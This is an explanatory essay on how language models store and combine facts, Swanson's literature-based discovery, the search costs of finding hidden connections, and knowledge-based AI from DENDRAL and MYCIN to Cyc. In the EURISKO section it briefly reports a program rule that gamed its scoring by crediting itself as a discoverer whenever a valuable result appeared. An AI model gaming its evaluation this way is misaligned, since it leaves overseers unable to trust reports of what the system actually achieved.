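An LLM stores facts in billions of numbers, its parameters, rather than as statements in a formal language. It uses these parameters to calculate how probable each possible next word is. Training repeatedly adjusts them so that the word that actually came next in a text becomes more probable. After training on enough text about Oasis, the model will give "the Boardwalk" a high probability following the words "Oasis played their first gig at". But nobody writes a separate entry for this fact, or an index that lists it under both the band and the club, so the model can retrieve it only if the question sets off a calculation that leads to it.

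Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this by inventing 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and training small language models from scratch on their biographies. They then trained the models further on questions about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half. When each person had only one biography, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, they answered 96.6% correctly. Using a larger model or training for longer did not fix the problem with single biographies.

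To find the cause, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict facts about each person from the models' internal states. When a model had been trained on a single biography per person, a classifier could predict the employer at most about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on this date who studied at this university works here", and hadn't attached the employer to the person. When the biographies were varied, the classifier could predict nearly everything as soon as the person's name appeared.

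In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li tested what models could do with facts they could retrieve. One model could give everyone's birth month perfectly, but even after 25,000 practice examples it couldn't determine whether someone was born in an even-numbered month unless it wrote down the month first. Without written steps, models barely beat guessing when comparing two people's attributes. Even with written steps, they almost always failed to name a person from a description, unless the training text had put the description before the name.

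Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) independently found the same failure and named it the reversal curse. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". When the training facts put the description before the name, as in this example, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, it could do so 0% of the time, and it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the failure wasn't a general inability to reverse statements.

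Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the names of those parents, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in the training data, and the company may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals.

More text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, explain that even in training data covering the whole internet, many facts appear only rarely, and so perhaps in only one direction. They got much better results by also training models on reversed text. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little evidence that training fixes of this general kind lead a model to store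 a fact as a single unit. The models they examined seemed to store the forward and reverse versions separately.

### Newer models and written intermediate steps

The gap between directions is much smaller in recent models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, without thinking, could answer questions about 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the direct order and 74% when asked in reverse. With thinking, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

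Popularity made a larger difference. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking improved recall by 20.1 points for the rare facts and 11.3 points for the popular ones. This matters for discovery because an overlooked connection is more likely to involve an obscure finding than a famous one.

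Surprisingly, thinking helps models answer even questions with no steps to work through, such as where Oasis first played. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall*, using models that can answer with thinking switched on or off. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated many times. This raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence once helped less, so some of the benefit comes from having more computation before answering. Beyond a certain length, though, more repetition made the results worse.

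The content of the thinking mattered too. While thinking, models tended to list facts related to the question. When the researchers removed any facts that gave away the answer and supplied the rest to the model with thinking switched off, it recovered most of the benefit of thinking. But the model sometimes invented related facts, and its final answer was then more likely to be wrong.

Some of what looks like reasoning in an LLM is a way of retrieving stored facts. In Newell's terms, it is part of the work of accessing knowledge. Models don't always do this work when they should. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling one reasoning model to think step by step improved its factual recall by a little over one percentage point, although the same cue did not help with mathematics. The gain is small, but it shows that the model wasn't recalling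 as much as it could by default.

Combining two stored facts is harder than recalling one. To name the birthplace of a novel's author, a model must first find the author, who links the two facts, and then the birthplace. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that models can fail such questions while answering both halves correctly, often because later stages of the computation don't use the intermediate answer. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested this on artificial data, with models that answered without writing out steps. A standard model answered almost no two-fact questions when the linking item hadn't appeared in any two-fact question during training. They also designed three versions of a model that passes the linking item on explicitly, and two of the three answered almost perfectly when trained only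 on answers. When one of these models was trained to predict every word, as LLMs are, its accuracy on two-fact questions rose and then fell, though it could still recall both facts.

Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't always help, at least in models of modest size. An instalment of *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models with 8 billion parameters three people's birth years and some statements about who was born in the same year as whom. The models then had to follow one of these links to find a birth year. The best models scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and adding unrelated text removed most of that advantage. The models were trained on a trillion words and word fragments, far fewer than the strongest commercial systems, so the result is better evidence about how late this ability appears in training than about what leading models can do.

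Writing out intermediate steps removes much of the difficulty in combining facts. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts about categories, then trained it to write out its reasoning about them. If it had learned that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, for example, it had to infer that dogs are warm-blooded. It did about as well on such inferences as when it had all the facts in its prompt. It also improved on a separate set of facts it had never practised reasoning about, which suggests it had learned a general way of using its memory.

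Pure reversals remained difficult. If a fact about a person is stored only under her name, the description doesn't lead directly to the name. The model can generate candidate names and check the facts stored under each. This worked well above chance, but much less well than having the facts in the prompt, because the model often made mistakes in checking. A well-indexed database could answer the question with a single lookup, but the model has to search, and the search only works if it generates the right name and identifies it as the match.

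## Applying what is known: connections that nobody has drawn

A language model that fails to name the birthplace of a novel's author may still contain both of the facts it needs. In science, related facts may be in journals with no readers in common. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1986 that published findings can together imply a conclusion that nobody has drawn. He called such conclusions undiscovered public knowledge.

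*Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser's 1996 review of their first ten years of searching, describes a simple form of this. One group of papers shows that some factor, A, changes a condition of the body, B. Another shows that the same change in B affects a disease, C. Anyone who read both groups could conclude that A might affect C, but probably nobody has if the two literatures are complementary and noninteractive. Complementary literatures together support something that neither supports alone. Noninteractive literatures don't cite each other, and other papers have seldom or never cited them together.

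These conditions concern only the published record, so somebody may have had the idea and never written it down. Swanson and Smalheiser accept that they can't rule this out, and claim only that they found no trace of it in print.

They blame specialisation for the gaps. When a field grows too big to follow, it tends to split, so each scientist still has a manageable literature to read. But the number of possible connections between fields grows faster than the number of fields. Ten fields make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

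Public knowledge can go undiscovered in other ways. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues mention articles that no living person has read, and hypotheses proposed in one paper and tested by chance in another without anyone noticing. The fully informed agent would hold all these papers but would still have to bring the right ones together.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

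Swanson's first example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood stops flowing properly to the fingers and toes, typically in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later tool for finding such connections, recounts the order of his search:

1. He searched the literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and unusually stiff red blood cells.
2. He then searched for articles about these properties of blood whose titles didn't mention Raynaud's.
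3. Some of those articles reported that eating fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.
4. So fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

A doctor could have followed the whole argument in a minute. But people who treated Raynaud's patients and people who studied fish oil had little reason to read about each other's subject. Swanson (1990), in *Medical literature as a potential source of new knowledge*, stressed that the two sets of articles support the conclusion only when combined.

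The first clinical trial to show a benefit was *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. Neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew who was taking which. The researchers cooled the patients' hands and timed how long it took for blood flow in a finger to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from about 31 minutes at the start to about 47 minutes after six weeks.

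The benefit appeared in patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without any other disease, but not in those whose Raynaud's was secondary to another illness. After six or twelve weeks, the researchers could no longer induce an attack in 5 of 11 primary patients taking fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 taking olive oil. The trial therefore supported Swanson's hypothesis for some patients, but it was so small that the result would have changed if a few people had responded differently.

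Swanson's connection between Raynaud's and fish oil led to surprisingly little follow-up, and seems to have interested information scientists more than doctors. Eighteen years later, Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, searched for papers that mentioned both and found five. Three, including Swanson's original paper, were about discovering things by searching text. One was the 1989 trial. The last found no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's came with another blood disorder, which agrees with the trial's result for secondary Raynaud's.

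Swanson also probably didn't find the connection by search alone. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, a critical essay on the field, points out that he had Raynaud's syndrome, as well as frequent migraines, which were the subject of his next example. In 2006 he proposed that endurance athletes might be at greater risk of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. He was a lifelong runner and had the disorder. According to the essay, he used his method more to gather evidence for hypotheses he already found interesting than to discover new ones. That doesn't make the hypotheses any worse, but it means his interests had already largely determined where he looked.

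### Magnesium and migraine

Swanson found eleven indirect connections between migraine and magnesium. For example, magnesium can inhibit "spreading depression", a wave of reduced activity in the brain's cortex that may play a part in migraine. Researchers had also used magnesium-deficient rats as a model of epilepsy, which others had associated with migraine. In 1988, Swanson predicted that a lack of magnesium might contribute to migraine. Eleven weak connections support a hypothesis better than one, as long as they don't all depend on the same evidence.

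*The promise of connected science*, a forum post, quotes the writer Michael Nielsen as saying that a few earlier papers had tentatively suggested the link between magnesium and migraine, mostly in passing, and that most scientists ignored them. Swanson's contribution in this case was to assemble enough evidence that people took the idea seriously. By 1996, more than a dozen research groups had reported either that migraine patients lacked magnesium or that they responded well to magnesium supplements.

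In one of the later trials, *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium* (1996), 81 patients took magnesium or a placebo for twelve weeks. By the last four weeks, the frequency of attacks had fallen by 41.6% in the magnesium group and 15.8% in the placebo group. The evidence as a whole was less clear, even thirty years after Swanson's prediction. *Magnesium in Migraine Prophylaxis* (2018), a systematic review of trials published between 1990 and 2016, found five that met its standards. Two of the five were in its highest class of evidence, and only one of those two found a significant reduction in attacks.

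### Why a connection is only a hypothesis

If A affects B and B is linked to C, it doesn't follow that A will improve C. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter. Thick blood might be a by-product of Raynaud's rather than a cause, in which case thinning the blood would do nothing for the fingers. Or fish oil might do harm through another route that outweighs the benefit. Swanson and Smalheiser say that linking two literatures doesn't prove anything, and that its purpose is to identify a possibility worth investigating.

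One of Swanson and Smalheiser's examples shows how a link can mislead. Clinical evidence suggested that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect people against Alzheimer's disease. They found an indirect connection suggesting the opposite, because another of the drug's effects might worsen patients' thinking. An agent that knew only one of these routes could have confidently concluded that the drug helps, or that it harms, depending on which route it knew. An agent that knew both would still need to know which effect is larger, and the published findings might not include that.

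A more general difficulty, described by Smalheiser and colleagues, is that hypotheses further from what people already know are more surprising but, other things being equal, less likely to be true. If the steroid dexamethasone helps people with COVID-19, similar steroids probably will too, but that guess is too obvious to interest many scientists. An agent that looked for surprising connections instead would mostly find false ones.

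By one count, groups working on literature-based discovery published roughly 25 specific hypotheses in more than thirty years, starting in the 1980s, and experiments reportedly confirmed some of them. That isn't many, but few people were looking, and most biologists never used the tools. The count doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out the connections that researchers examined and dropped, and the published hypotheses that nobody tested.

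### The cost of looking

An agent with perfect recall could try to compare everything it knows with everything else, without judging where to look. Suppose it holds a hundred million papers. The number of pairs is about 10^8 × 10^8 ÷ 2, or 5 × 10^15. If the agent has a million processors and each takes a millisecond to compare a pair, it will finish in about 58 days.

Some conclusions require combining three papers, though. A hundred million papers form about 1.7 × 10^23 triples, and the same machines would take about 5 million years to check them.

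A millisecond is also very optimistic. It might be enough to check whether two papers share an unusual word, but deciding whether two findings together imply anything interesting takes longer. The table gives the times for a million processors at a millisecond and at ten seconds per combination. It also shows the effect of first narrowing the search to 100,000 papers.

| Search | Combinations | At a millisecond each | At ten seconds each |
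|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from 100 million papers | 5 × 10^15 | 58 days | 1,600 years |
| Triples from 100 million papers | 1.7 × 10^23 | 5 million years | 53 billion years |
| Pairs from 100,000 papers | 5 × 10^9 | 5 seconds | 14 hours |
| Triples from 100,000 papers | 1.7 × 10^14 | 46 hours | 53 years |

Discarding 999 of every thousand papers leaves about a millionth as many pairs to search and a billionth as many triples. No plausible improvement in hardware would help as much. But the agent has to discard the right papers, and a rule such as "ignore papers from other fields" would have discarded the ones Swanson needed.

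Even after comparing every pair, the agent would have to investigate the promising ones. If only one pair in a million looked promising, that would still leave 5 billion candidates, and many of them would need an experiment.

Wren shows how abundant the candidate connections are. He processed 12.9 million records from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles, and counted two items, such as a gene, disease or drug, as associated if they appeared in the same record. The resulting network had about 113,000 items and nearly 11 million direct associations. Even an item with few associations was usually associated with something very common, such as "blood", which was associated with a vast number of other items. So almost every item was indirectly linked to almost every other. Wren concluded that it is easy to find indirect links but hard to judge which are worth a closer look.

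He then checked where Swanson's discoveries would come in an automatic ranking by number of shared associations. Fish oil came 1,025th on the list for Raynaud's, and magnesium came 166th on the list for migraine. A better measure, which favours specific associations over general ones, put them lower still, at 1,512th and 458th. The lists included associations already known to scientists, so these ranks somewhat overstate how many new ideas came ahead of Swanson's. Even so, a laboratory testing one item a week from the top of the first Raynaud's list would have needed nearly twenty years to reach fish oil.

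Better judgement can come from text alone, at least in some fields. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* describes a 2019 study by Tshitoyan and colleagues, who trained a simple language-processing program on 3.3 million materials science abstracts. The program represented each word as a list of 200 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts had similar lists. The researchers then ranked materials by how similar the lists for their names were to the list for "thermoelectric", a term for materials that can turn heat into electricity.

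To test the ranking, the researchers trained the program only on abstracts published before a given year and checked which materials scientists studied next. Within five years, the 50 highest-ranked materials were on average eight times as likely as a random material to become the subject of thermoelectric research, and three times as likely as a random material that passed a basic physical test for the property. This is a real gain, but it only measures whether scientists went on to study a material, which may turn out to be useless. Three of the top five candidates from 2009 had produced good measurements within a decade.

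### Patel's question and the replies to it

In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an April 2025 conversation with the writer Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised so many facts had made no discovery by connecting them. His example of such a discovery was Swanson's work linking magnesium to migraine. He said that supplements had then cured a lot of migraines, which is a stronger claim than the trials support. Patel said he had originally put the question to Dario Amodei.

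The economist Alex Tabarrok reprinted the question on Marginal Revolution that February. He recalled joking in 2023 that the models had probably made such discoveries and people just hadn't asked for them, but by 2025 he was less sure.

Alexander replied that people can't do it either. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", but hardly anyone notices that they share an old root meaning luck until they read it in an etymological dictionary. The connection then looks obvious. Checking a connection is much easier than finding it, and knowing all the relevant facts doesn't mean that you will connect them.

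Patel accepted that nobody is logically omniscient, but he argued that people can make such discoveries. His example was David Anthony's *The Horse, the Wheel, and Language*. As Patel tells it, Anthony noticed that languages across India and Europe share words for things like wheels and carts. These things have existed for only about 6,000 years, so the languages must descend from that of a group who lived after the wheel appeared. Genetic evidence later pointed to such a group, the Yamnaya. The argument resembles Swanson's examples because it combines evidence from two fields, linguistics and archaeology.

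Alexander didn't think the example showed much about memory. He pictured a very able person who thinks about a subject for years, tries good heuristics, and eventually gets lucky. A chess program can't examine every possible move either, and it plays well only because it has good rules for choosing which ones to consider. He thought an AI system might match people at making connections if someone set it up to compare things systematically and keep notes. But with the heuristics of early 2025, he expected it to face too many combinations to search.

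The arithmetic above supports Alexander's explanation of why such discoveries are rare, but it doesn't explain why the models had made none. Anthony's success doesn't show how many discoveries to expect from a well-read machine, either. Patel assumed that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised everything would notice some cures, but no such person has existed, so nobody knows. The nearest evidence comes from the field that Swanson founded, whose members published only about 25 hypotheses despite having software and millions of records. The person who wrote the forum post about Swanson raised Patel's question about humans, asking why, if scientists are missing so much, other people weren't mining the literature and making discoveries.

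Kokotajlo, more practically, said that hardly anyone had seriously tried to build a system around the models for this purpose, that larger models might do better, and above all that nobody had trained them to do it. Training a model to predict text does little to reward looking for connections that no text contains. Patel thought that Google DeepMind had tried something of the kind, and he wondered why companies wouldn't train for something so valuable. Kokotajlo said a suitable training environment would be very hard to build. Running a model's code shows at once whether it works, but checking whether a model has found a cure might mean waiting years for a clinical trial.

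*How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* gives another reason to doubt that ordinary training would be enough. Language models learn to produce probable text, but a new idea is by definition improbable. Pushing a model towards improbable text also produces nonsense, and balancing novelty against nonsense is, according to the essay, an unsolved problem.

Another reply is that language models don't think between prompts. *LLM Daydreaming*, a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that human researchers, by contrast, never really stop thinking, and an idea about something they read years ago may come to them in the shower. A model's parameters also stay fixed after training, so it doesn't learn from what it has just worked out. Gwern compares it to a person with amnesia who can't form new memories, and he knows of no such person who has made a major discovery.

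He proposes a remedy that would run in the background:

1. Pick two ideas from memory at random.
2. Have a model look for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. Have another model judge whether the connection is new, coherent and useful.
4. Store the good ones, so that later rounds can combine them with other ideas.

Storing the good connections lets the system build combinations of three or more ideas without searching all the triples. But the system will miss a useful triple if no pair in it looks interesting by itself. Gwern expects nearly all pairs to be worthless, and guesses that the process might make a model up to about twenty times as expensive to run. He presents the process as an illustration and admits he doesn't know how people really do this. His evidence about people is mostly introspection. Choosing pairs purely at random would also be a poor way to search 5 × 10^15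 of them.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a deeper objection in a 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI Model*. He argued that important discoveries come from asking questions nobody has thought to ask, and that a system trained to give good answers will only fill gaps in what people already know. If he is right, connecting papers is a modest kind of discovery, and an agent could become very good at it without making a discovery as important as Copernicus's.

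Patel also reasoned that if the models fail to exploit their knowledge only because they lack general intelligence, a system with both should discover a great deal very quickly. Kokotajlo agreed, and said his own forecast of rapid progress hadn't taken much account of this. On this view, vast knowledge achieves little by itself but multiplies the value of any improvement in reasoning.

### What AI systems had found by late 2026

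By the autumn of 2026, it was no longer plausible that AI systems had discovered nothing. Much of the evidence comes from mathematics. Kokotajlo's explanation implies that progress should come first there, because an agent needs no new measurements and can often check a result without waiting for an experiment.

In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported results on a FrontierMath set of 68 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI systems solved 2 of them in a run with a fixed budget, and reportedly 5 across all attempts. People posed the problems, and mathematicians had access to the same published mathematics as the systems, so the systems contributed reasoning and search. The rise from 2 to 5 suggests that more search helps, although it could also reflect different systems or methods. At least 63 problems remained unsolved, and missing measurements can't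 explain those failures. If the problems can be solved from accepted axioms, their solutions follow from what mathematicians already know, but nobody has derived them yet.

A problem can stay on a list of open questions after someone has solved it in a paper that the list's keepers never saw. A system that finds that paper has done something useful, which Smalheiser and colleagues would count as recovering undiscovered public knowledge, but it has retrieved a proof rather than produced one. Anyone who credits a system with a solution therefore has to search the literature as well as check the argument.

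In October, OpenAI released a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not made public (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof might contain errors. A Lean proof gives very good assurance that a conclusion follows from its premises, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and that the result is new and worth having. The number of manuscripts is therefore an upper limit on the number of discoveries. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many problems the model attempted.

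Even if many of the manuscripts were wrong or unoriginal, the rest would refute the claim that models can't get anything new out of what they have learned. The collection is weaker evidence against Wolf's view. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), it includes a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture and a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, but mathematicians had been asking about both for generations.

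Outside mathematics, it is harder to tell what the AI contributed. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the enzyme system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, people supplied some of the essential knowledge during the work and may also have shown Claude where to look. Claude might still have noticed something they had missed. Checking this would require comparing the information the scientists gave Claude with its responses.

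This dispute matters for Patel's question because he asked about connections that a model draws from what it has memorised. A scientist who tells a model about a puzzling enzyme has already narrowed the search from all of biology to one small part of it, just as the ailments narrowed Swanson's search. The model may then need only ordinary reasoning to make the connection. The Erdős problems also narrow the search, since each one specifies the statement to prove.

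A cleaner test would resemble the one on thermoelectric materials. Researchers would train a capable model only on text from before some date, ask it for promising medical connections without suggesting a disease or a drug, and count how many of its best proposals later trials confirmed. The date restriction is essential because a model whose training text already links fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome can repeat Swanson's discovery without making the connection itself.

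## Accounts that locate intelligence in knowledge

In the 1960s, many AI researchers assumed that a program's power came from its method of inference. According to O'Reilly's *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, they thought the right search technique would solve all their problems. Opinion began to change in the 1970s, and Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford adopted his motto, "The power resides in the knowledge". On this view, an agent that holds two related papers but never connects them probably lacks further knowledge, such as a rule of thumb about which papers to compare.

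*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987; expanded 1991) argues for this view at length. It defines intelligence as "the power to rapidly find an adequate solution" in what looks to an observer like an immense space of possibilities.

Trying all 10,000 codes on a four-digit padlock, at five seconds each, would take about 14 hours. Someone who knows that the owner used a birthday, written as day and month, has 366 codes to try, which would take about half an hour. If she also knows the date, she can open the lock at once. An onlooker who doesn't know about the birthday might take her for a brilliant codebreaker. Lenat and Feigenbaum joke about this kind of mistake when they say that intelligence is in the eye of the uninformed beholder.

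Knowledge can also make a search feasible when faster hardware can't. If the manager with 300 nurses and a holiday rota to fill doubles the speed of her computer, she can add only one more nurse in the same time. But suppose she knows that the nurses belong to ten wards of 30, and that no rule involves nurses from different wards. She can then solve each ward separately, with about a billion rotas per ward, or 10 billion altogether, which an ordinary computer can search.

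Lenat and Feigenbaum's Knowledge Principle is that a system performs at a high level "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". They count methods, metaphors and rules of thumb as knowledge, as well as facts. They emphasise specific knowledge because they think general methods leave too many possibilities to search.

The benefit of more knowledge depends on how much an agent already has. It needs some minimum to state a problem properly. After that, each addition helps more than the last until the agent is as good as a typical practitioner, and further additions mostly cover rare cases. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules were enough to reach the practitioner's level in many useful tasks, and that adding about the same number again would bring the agent most of the way to full expertise. So a fully informed agent would need almost none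 of what it knows for any one task.

They also proposed that intelligence doesn't require a sophisticated, undiscovered reasoning mechanism. They argued that reasoning strategies are knowledge that a standard program can apply. This is compatible with Ryle's regress argument, because the program applies rules without looking up another rule. But counting strategies as knowledge makes the Knowledge Principle hard to refute, because if a system does better by reasoning better, they can say that it knows a better strategy.

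### Programs and people with specialised knowledge

Their main example was DENDRAL, a program that Stanford researchers began developing in 1965 to work out the structure of molecules. A chemist might know which atoms a substance contains but not how they are connected. The table shows how each source of information reduced the number of possible structures for one compound, C20H43N.

| Information added | Structures remaining | Share removed |
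|---|---|---|
| Topology alone | 42,867,912 | – |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 | 66% |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 | 91% |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 16% |
| Rules for interpreting NMR data | 1 | All but one |

Lenat and Feigenbaum point out that, perhaps by 1995, a computer with 43 million processors could have made a blind search 43 million times faster. But in 1965, researchers could already ask chemists how they avoided the search.

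The example is persuasive, but its last step required data about the sample as well as general knowledge. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) measures how atoms in a sample respond to a magnetic field, and the rules for interpreting it are useless until somebody has measured the sample. An agent that knew all the rules but had no NMR data would still have had more than a million candidates.

MYCIN, another Stanford program, recommended antibiotics for serious infections using several hundred if-then rules that its developers had drawn from specialists. It used a simple reasoning method, starting from a possible conclusion and looking for rules that would establish it, then for rules that would establish those rules' conditions. It prompted the doctor for any facts it still needed.

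In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) compared the program MYCIN with nine human prescribers on ten cases of meningitis. Eight specialists judged the recommendations without knowing which were MYCIN's. They rated 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five specialists on the Stanford faculty. So a simple reasoner with the right rules matched experts, though its lead over the best specialist was only two judgments out of 80. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, Lenat said that MYCIN did this job better than most experts, which fits the result but is a strong claim to base on ten cases.

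Studies of chess players suggest that human experts also depend on specialised knowledge. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed positions from real games for five seconds each to a master, a good club player and a beginner. The master could replace about 16 of roughly 25 pieces, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage largely disappeared. He remembered real positions well because he recognised familiar groups of pieces, not because his memory was unusually good in general. He could remember a group as easily as a beginner remembered a single piece.

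Later experiments with more players found that masters keep a small advantage even on random positions, perhaps because some familiar patterns occur by chance. A more serious limitation is that the original experiment tested how well players remember positions, not how well they choose moves. It shows that masters have a great deal of specialised knowledge, which plausibly helps them notice promising moves, but it doesn't measure how much of their playing strength comes from this knowledge and how much from calculating ahead.

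### Why specialised knowledge wasn't enough

Expert systems such as MYCIN failed abruptly outside their subjects. Lenat joked that if you asked MYCIN how to treat a broken bicycle, it would diagnose the bicycle with a kind of meningitis. The computer scientist John McCarthy gave a more worrying example. For a patient with cholera, MYCIN recommended two weeks of an antibiotic that would kill the bacteria, but nothing for the diarrhoea, which would kill the patient first. MYCIN had no rules about how an illness develops over time.

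Lenat and Feigenbaum responded with the Breadth Hypothesis, that coping with unexpected situations often requires falling back on more general knowledge or drawing an analogy with knowledge from a distant subject. If someone drills a hole through the base of a milling machine, a factory worker can see that the machine will still work for large parts but small ones might fall through. A scheduling program that represents the machine only as available or unavailable can't adapt this way. Lenat and Feigenbaum called the idea a hypothesis because they thought there was less evidence for it than for the Knowledge Principle.

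Part of their evidence came from two programs Lenat had written to make discoveries. The first, AM, started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. One rule was to take an extreme result of an operation and look at what produces it. For example, the overlap of two sets is smallest when it is empty, so AM looked at pairs of sets with nothing in common and arrived at the concept of disjoint sets. It also rediscovered prime numbers. But after a while it stopped making discoveries. Lenat could restart it by adding new rules, but it always soon stopped again.

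Lenat thought AM might keep going if it could also improve its rules, so he built EURISKO to do that. In 1981 it designed the fleet that won a space-battle game tournament, although Lenat checked its work every morning, deleted its bad rules, and gave himself 60% of the credit. One rule EURISKO invented earned a nearly perfect score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable. EURISKO ran for several thousand hours of computer time on half a dozen subjects, but eventually it too stopped making progress.

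Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that AM and EURISKO had started with too little knowledge. They reasoned that a system learns faster the more it knows, so one that begins with very little learns slowly. This explanation is plausible, but nobody gave AM a large store of general knowledge to see whether it would keep making discoveries. Lenat had offered another explanation in 1984, with John Seely Brown. AM stored mathematical concepts as short Lisp programs, and a small change to one of these often produced another meaningful concept, while a small change to a rule of thumb usually produced nonsense. If that was the main obstacle, EURISKO needed a better way to represent its knowledge, and more facts alone might not have helped.

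### Cyc

Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to supply the general knowledge he thought these programs lacked. He explained that his team began with 400 articles of different kinds from a one-volume encyclopedia of about 30,000. They were more interested in what the writers assumed readers already knew than in what the articles stated. One article reported that Napoleon had died and that the news had saddened Wellington. Any reader can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon, but a program can infer this only if it has the information that people live for one continuous stretch of time and must be alive to be sad.

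In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum set out a three-stage plan for Cyc, a knowledge base. People would first enter knowledge by hand for about a decade, using about 200 person-years of work and $50 million. This stage required just under a million "frames", or structured entries, which Lenat and Feigenbaum thought was about as many concepts as a person knows. Once Cyc had enough knowledge to understand ordinary text, it would learn faster by reading, and after about another decade it would have human-level knowledge. It would then have to do its own research to go beyond what humans knew.

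They were much less sure of this schedule than of the Knowledge Principle. In the profile *Doug Lenat*, Lenat says that a 2–10% chance of dramatically affecting how the world works is worth taking. He seems to have thought the project would probably fail.

Cyc never switched to learning by reading, which Lenat had once expected it to do by 1995. When he and Gary Marcus described the system in 2023, people were still checking every new statement by hand. In a history of the project quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), Yuxi Liu estimates that Cyc took 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million to reach about 30 million assertions, and concludes that it failed. The machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos had already called it the most notorious failure in the history of AI.

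Others were more sympathetic to Cyc. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, quotes a researcher whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades. The researcher says Cyc still captures more of the range of human thought than the billion-fact databases common in industry. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023), who never managed to use Cyc himself, calls it "a magnificent experiment" but thinks it showed that logic alone cannot capture what happens in the world. The company Lenat founded to develop Cyc also survived for decades by selling systems to businesses and government agencies.

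Outsiders had trouble judging these claims because the company published little and never reported Cyc's results on public benchmarks. Lenat reported that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer questions for the Cleveland Clinic predated the project. If so, general knowledge was at least reusable, but this doesn't show that it made Cyc flexible in unfamiliar situations, the effect the Breadth Hypothesis predicts.

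The failure counts most heavily against the prediction that a large enough store of hand-written knowledge would enable a system to learn for itself. Cyc had far exceeded its planned effort, and although a defender could say it still had too little knowledge, the prediction can't be tested if no amount would count as enough. We also can't tell from the project whether the main problem was the use of logic, the lack of a good way to learn, or the reliance on people to write everything down.

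### Smith's objection

In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that the plan had a deeper flaw, because Lenat and Feigenbaum had gone straight from broad claims about knowledge to building a database without explaining how its symbols would mean anything to the system itself. In his view, an encyclopedia is useful because its readers understand it and live in the world it describes, so even a perfect electric encyclopedia would not have a mind.

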